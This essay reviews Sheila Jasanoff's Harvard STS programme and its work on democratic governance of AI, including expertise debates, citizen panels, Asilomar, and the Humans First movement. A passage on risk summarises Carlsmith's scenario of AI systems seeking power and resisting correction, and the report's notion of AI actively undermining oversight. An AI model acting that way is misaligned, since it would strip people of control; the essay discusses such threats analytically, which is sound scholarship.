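Any such review needs a rule about who should answer. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, thought that STS had no such rule. They supported wider participation up to a point, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Politicians often have to decide before scientists agree, so they cannot wait to see whose claims turn out to be right.
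2. Some people without scientific qualifications have knowledge that a decision needs. After Chernobyl, sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, understood their land and flocks in ways that government scientists did not, as the sociologist Brian Wynne showed.
3. The farmers knew these things from specialised experience, which most of the public lacks. They were "experience-based experts", and "lay expertise" is a contradiction in terms.
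4. STS scholars had become so used to studying how people acquire the label "expert" that they could no longer say who deserved it. They therefore had no grounds for limiting who takes part in a technical decision. Collins and Evans called this the "Problem of Extension".
5. A good decision should therefore keep two kinds of rights apart. Specialists have a right to judge the technical part because of what they know, and everyone else has political rights as a citizen or as someone with a stake in the result.

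Jasanoff disagrees mainly with the last step. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), she replied that what counts as the technical question is a public matter. Experts who decide where the technical part begins and ends have already made a political choice. *No Funeral Bells*, which she later wrote with Simmet, makes the related point that choosing which facts should matter to a policy is a value judgement.

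In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) gives another reason, which builds on her earlier work on scientific advisers. Peers can check whether an adviser has the facts right, but the public needs some other way to hold advisers accountable for their judgement. She thinks reformers pay too much attention to sound data and unbiased individuals, and too little to the institutions that give the advice.

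Both sides have since restated their views. Wynne (2008) complained that Collins and Evans had misunderstood him, and distinguished disputes about who has knowledge from disputes about what the public cares about. Collins, Evans and Weinel, in *Expertise revisited II*, separate the technical phase of a decision from the political one. They also warned in *STS as science or politics?* (2017) that STS becomes one more political actor if it treats its own work as essentially political. Brown (2015), in *Politicizing science*, noticed that the whole debate was about how far participation should extend and that it neglected what the participants would do.

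Collins and Evans are right about a large class of questions about AI. People who know biology and how to test models should judge whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and a random group of citizens would add little. But their argument gives AI companies only limited support, because they hold that scientists outside their own specialism have no more authority than other citizens. An engineer who builds language models would have no special standing on unemployment, or on how much danger a society should accept. A nurse who uses a diagnostic system every day, however, may count as an expert on how it fails.

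Jasanoff is right that somebody has to choose what to test. A company may test whether its model helps people make weapons but ignore its effect on teenagers' friendships. Yet the public can hardly demand tests for an ability it has never heard of. Technical findings change what people think the problem is, so citizens and experts need to take turns. The public should set priorities, specialists should report what they find, and the public should then reconsider its priorities.

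This is difficult when companies hold the evidence. Collins and Evans rely on a small "core-set" of scientists who do the relevant work and criticise one another. In frontier AI, many of those people work for the companies whose products they would have to criticise, and outsiders often depend on the companies for access. Collins and Evans concede that pronouncements by secretive experts are a more pressing practical problem than unlimited participation. Jasanoff noted in 2003 that governments commonly leave safety studies to producers and that trade secrecy can hide the results. She added that regulators had not asked for important information about several chemicals until after a disaster. Both theories therefore support giving independent specialists access to the models and publishing more of what they find.

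### Practical objections to participation

Companies can use public participation as cover. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's own. The first model was about as capable as the second and showed less bias on a standard test. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle, about respect for disability rights, from this research.

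The exercise was more than public relations, because the public's rules measurably changed a model and one of them was used in a product. But the company chose the subject and decided which results to keep. The participants discussed how a chatbot should behave, and had no say in whether to build or release it. Jasanoff had complained in 2003 that reforms left the public out of corporate decisions about design. It would be harder to use such exercises as public relations if an independent organiser set the agenda and the company promised to explain publicly why it rejected a proposal.

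Another objection is that deliberation is too slow for a technology that changes every few months, but citizens can work quickly. In early 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen people, who produced recommendations on AI in three weekends. The experts writing standards for the AI Act missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, more than three years after the Commission's request. A panel could not realistically review every new model, and it would be useless in an emergency. But it could decide in advance what kinds of test results should stop a release, and officials could then apply that rule quickly.

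The hardest objection to answer is that small panels lack power. The Belgian panel met after EU negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the AI Act, so it could at most influence how governments applied the law. But the South Korean government had promised to respect the result of the 2017 exercise on nuclear reactors, and it resumed construction although the president had campaigned against the project. A panel can therefore have real power if a government commits beforehand to respect its result. Jasanoff's article does not explain when a government should make that commitment, and voters who dislike the result cannot remove a panel from office.

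## What the programme has said and done about AI

The programme's argument about AI began as an argument about genetics. In December 2015 the US National Academies and leading scientific organisations in China and Britain held the first international summit on editing human genes, in response to CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for altering DNA. Jasanoff did not want to leave decisions about its use to scientists. Her essay *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), written with Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, called for "inclusive deliberation", in which people outside science would help decide which questions to ask.

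The summit's organisers said that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo without "broad societal consensus", and in April 2017 the programme held a meeting on what that consensus would require. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. His case supports Jasanoff's doubts about professional self-restraint, but public deliberation would probably not have stopped him either.

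The programme's Global Observatory for Genome Editing grew out of these meetings. Its organisers prefer to begin debate with what people think a human being is, and object to the usual order, in which scientists first establish what is possible and everyone else then discusses the ethics. They don't expect the world to agree on what a human being is, and look for principles that would let people with different beliefs live together. Jasanoff calls this approach "cosmopolitan bioethics".

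The observatory held its own summit in May 2025, with more than 45 speakers. According to the Harvard STS Program, the organising committee then wrote a statement calling for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. The summit was about biotechnology, but the charter's title is broad enough to include AI. Dignity is a difficult basis for rules because both sides of a dispute can appeal to it. Some disabled people see embryo editing as an insult to lives like theirs, while parents who carry a fatal disease may feel the same about a ban.

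### Asilomar as a precedent for AI

Jasanoff's main example of scientists governing themselves is the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1974 molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed that experiments estimated to be more dangerous should have stricter laboratory containment, and the US National Institutes of Health used the idea in its 1976 guidelines. The organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda.

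In a 2023 essay for HKS Magazine, Jasanoff argued that the Asilomar conference, which many scientists remember as a success, let scientists claim that "they, and they alone" had the authority to regulate their research. In her view, they also defined the risk too narrowly, as an accidental release from a laboratory. When genetically modified crops arrived, people also cared about what they were prepared to eat and what kind of farming seemed natural.

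Scientists never quite had that authority to themselves, even at Harvard. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research and appointed a panel of residents to look into it. After hearing evidence for months, the panel let the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the federal ones. The episode weakens Jasanoff's account of the history but helps her larger case, because non-specialists mastered a technical dispute and reached a workable decision.

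AI researchers have borrowed the Asilomar name. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held an invitation-only meeting at the same conference centre and published 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". In March 2023 the institute issued an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Jasanoff rejected both the pause and its critics' argument that America's light regulation was enough. She wrote that the important issue was what people would do during a pause, and that the history of biotechnology suggested experts would use it to write their own rules. She wanted a longer public debate that would put AI "back onto the agenda of deliberative democracy".

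The comparison fits the 2017 meeting well, because invited specialists chose the principles there. It is less fair to the 2023 letter, which asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. The letter also said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, a view the programme shares.

The two cases also differ in practical ways. Most of the biologists worked at universities and needed federal grants, so the government could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. AI companies raise their own money and compete with one another, and none of the leading ones paused as the letter asked. Biologists could also use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has released it openly. Fears about recombinant DNA eased as experiments accumulated, which allowed officials to relax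 the rules, but fears about AI may not ease in the same way.

### Conferences and campus events

The programme's public work on AI started that month with a lecture by Bill de Blasio, a former mayor of New York. He argued that citizens are capable of making political decisions about AI, and that talk of a race with China should not end the debate. He proposed licences, legal liability, product safety rules and regular congressional hearings, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bill de Blasio Discusses Artificial Intelligence Pitfalls in Harvard Kennedy School Lecture*. These proposals are more concrete than most of the programme's own.

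De Blasio then helped Jasanoff and two students, Nicole Bassoff and Aishani Aatresh, to organise the programme's largest AI event, which ran from 30 November to 2 December 2023. In its announcement, *Conference on AI & Democracy* (2023), the Harvard STS Program complained that industry leaders treated regulation as mostly a matter for technical experts, and called for "a people's movement to bring AI development under democratic control". About 300 people came, according to the programme's *2023 Newsletter* (2023).

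The psychologist Sherry Turkle opened the conference with a lecture on chatbots that imitate empathy. She argued that people who turn to these chatbots for intimacy become worse at handling discomfort and listening to others, which harms democracy as well as friendship. In the discussion afterwards, the speakers asked whether defending "human empathy" might entrench an idea of empathy shaped by race, class or gender.

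The other speakers came from unusually varied backgrounds for a conference on AI. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, and Sean O'Brien, head of the Teamsters union, spoke about workers. Brando Benifei, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, joined the panel on regulation, and Congressman Ted Lieu spoke on his own. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, shared a panel on social movements with Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines.

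Williams's campaign is an encouraging precedent in some ways, because activists and smaller states got a treaty in 1997 even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But a treaty on advanced AI would achieve much less without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

On the last day, small groups stayed behind to write. The programme published online a draft statement of principles for governing AI and invited comments. Inviting comments fits the programme's belief in participation, but most of the featured speakers led organisations or held professional positions, and the draft does not bind any of them.

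Later events were smaller. The Harvard STS Program's *AI & Democracy Symposium* (2024), which students helped to organise that April, included officials and campaigners, among them Mark Lannigan from the office of Senator Ed Markey. In April 2025 the programme's undergraduate fellows held a panel on how generative AI was affecting their education. To prepare, they held two dinners where students discussed Harvard's policy of "responsible experimentation". The Harvard STS Program's *Conferences, Workshops, and Panels* page describes another workshop, in April 2026, on how the pressure to use AI in classrooms relates to campus labour disputes and private money in universities. These subjects are more modest than the control of AI development, but students and staff have a better chance of changing a university's rules than a technology company's plans.

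Lannigan returned in October 2025 for a public dialogue with Bassoff on the stories that policymakers tell about AI. By autumn 2026 the Harvard STS Program listed him as an affiliate, and on 16 November he was due to give a talk titled "Whose AI? Whose Justice?" on how Congress has approached AI.

### Humans First

The programme's most direct step towards a "people's movement" was a town hall for students on 11 March 2026. The Harvard STS Program's invitation, *The Future Must Be Human* (2026), asked how a few billionaires had come to define progress, and described the event as "part of a new grassroots movement Humans First". In a notice for its New York meeting six days later, Humans First said it wanted to put AI in the hands of "everyday Americans, instead of Big AI", which is close to the programme's own aim.

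The movement was less grassroots in origin than its language suggested. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the movement to talks in 2025 between Joe Allen, a former correspondent on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, and the leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Two people from the centre incorporated the group in January 2026, and the centre gave it a loan. Transformer discloses that its main funder has also given the centre millions of dollars.

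Humans First began as a non-partisan group. The progressive organiser Alexander McCoy led its left wing, and its right wing was led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. At the New York town hall, Spitfire News found that the audience was mostly liberal and that three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organising, while Allen sat at the back.

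The arrangement lasted about a month after the Harvard meeting. In April Humans First became a conservative organisation with Kremer as chair, and began to turn its left wing into a separate body. McCoy and Allen left. Kremer told Transformer that supporters on each side would not trust a group with formal ties to the other. Attacks from pro-industry conservatives, who called Humans First a front for the left, also seem to have contributed to the split.

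Humans First has been busy since then:

- In May it organised a letter from more than 60 allies of President Trump, including Bannon. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that they wanted mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, which is not far from the licensing that de Blasio, a Democrat, had proposed at Harvard.
- In July it promoted a national day of protest against data centres. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* gives the scale, but the protesters Transformer met in New Jersey mostly knew little about the group beyond its name.
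- In October it published an "America First AI Policy", which included export controls and visa restrictions, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

Its influence is uncertain. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration who said that nobody in the group had access to the White House. The programme's later calendars list no further events with Humans First, and the visa proposal would fit poorly with the programme's cosmopolitan ethics. The episode shows how hard it is to keep a broad movement together, since people on the left and right agreed that companies had too much power over AI but could not stay in one organisation.

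### Jasanoff and Wattenberg on risk

The Center for AI Safety is best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Jasanoff is wary of such talk, as she explained in April 2024 on a Harvard podcast with the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg and the statistician Susan Murphy. In the Harvard Gazette's transcript, *Is AI friend or foe?*, she complained that people link AI with extinction but offer "very little specificity about the pathways". She asked whether they imagined AI seizing nuclear arsenals or people losing the capacity to think for themselves, and said that the promises of AI were described in much more detail.

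This complaint was reasonable about newspapers and films, but specialists had already described pathways. In a 2022 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke one pathway into steps and gave each a probability. In his scenario, developers become able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, and they have strong reasons to do so. Systems with safe aims prove harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to use. Some of the unsafe systems seek power, people fail to correct them, and humanity permanently loses control. Separating the steps lets readers dispute each one.

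The evidence has also become more specific since 2024. The first International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired for some 30 governments, came out in January 2025. It distinguished "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on the systems so much that they stop overseeing them. The passive kind is close to Jasanoff's second suggestion. The February 2026 edition noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

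Her objection therefore no longer works against claims of severe harm in general. It still has some force against claims of extinction, because testers can measure whether a model helps with a pathogen or breaks into a network, but not whether such an attack would kill everyone. Her objection is also in tension with her own advice to start from what is unknown. If regulators waited for a detailed pathway before taking a threat seriously, they would repeat the habit she criticises in risk assessors.

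Wattenberg made a related point using the steam engine. Early users rightly worried about exploding boilers, but they could hardly have predicted the damage industry eventually caused to the ozone layer. He thought the best response to such uncertainty was to watch closely and gather information. Jasanoff agreed, and asked who would be responsible for this. In her experience, societies rarely fund such work because "brakes are not as exciting as accelerators". The United States, for example, began investing in waste management long after it began investing in production, and only after disasters such as the contamination around nuclear weapons plants.

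Wattenberg replied that a safe driver needs not only brakes but also a clear view, a speedometer, a warning light and an airbag, which for AI might be economic support for people who lose their jobs. His list is more useful to a regulator than a choice between faster and slower. But these instruments also cost money, and Jasanoff's point still applies to them. Britain gave its first government AI safety team £100 million in 2023, a large sum for public work of this kind, while the biggest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment.

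They also differed over what drives the technology. Jasanoff suggested that computer scientists' personalities might be narrowing the idea of intelligence, and asked whose preferences investors were backing. Wattenberg accepted that people's biases matter, but said that the technology also makes some things easy and others hard, whatever its designers want. Science fiction had led people to expect mathematical, literal-minded machines, but the early surprises were pictures and humour. Co-production allows for this influence of the technology itself, but in the podcast Jasanoff said much more about money and institutions.

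On ethics, Jasanoff recalled a discussion of nanotechnology at which someone asked whether bioethicists had ever told scientists to stop a line of research, and nobody could name a case. She has long complained that ethics is considered too late, and she wanted people to begin instead by asking what a good society needs. Murphy spoke more practically about her team's work, which involves designing algorithms that send suggestions to people with health problems and checking whether the messages overburden them. Jasanoff admired this work but pointed out that a programme to nudge people towards healthier food does nothing about the companies that put processed snacks in children's lunchboxes.

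In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and Parliament made doing so a criminal offence in 1990. The example supports Jasanoff's argument that regulation is "a profoundly ethical act" because it expresses where a society thinks people should and should not go. Warnock's committee stopped a line of research because Parliament turned its judgement into law. An AI company's ethics board has no such backing, and the company's managers can usually overrule it.

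### Influence on policy

There is little evidence that the programme has directly changed AI policy. In her 2022 talk to Harvard Kennedy School alumni, Jasanoff said that the European Food Safety Authority, a French agency for food and health safety, the US National Academies and the Thailand Institute of Justice had all sought the programme's advice or asked for lectures. Her examples concerned risk, biosecurity and the relationship between technology and law, and none was specifically about AI.

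Politicians have since taken part in the programme's events, but they had mostly made up their minds beforehand. Benifei spoke at Harvard a week before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act and nearly six months after the Parliament had adopted its position. In April 2023, seven months before the conference, Lieu and Markey introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. A year later, Jasanoff asked on the podcast whether this was the sort of thing people were worried about.

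Laws on AI increasingly mention consultation and fundamental rights, but this is not good evidence of the programme's influence, because trade unions, civil liberties groups and many other academics have asked for the same things. To show that the programme made a difference, someone would need to find a clause, an amendment or an official's decision that changed after contact with its work. Lannigan's career is the most obvious place to look, since he has worked both in the Senate and at the programme, though he may have brought as many ideas from Congress to Harvard as he took back.
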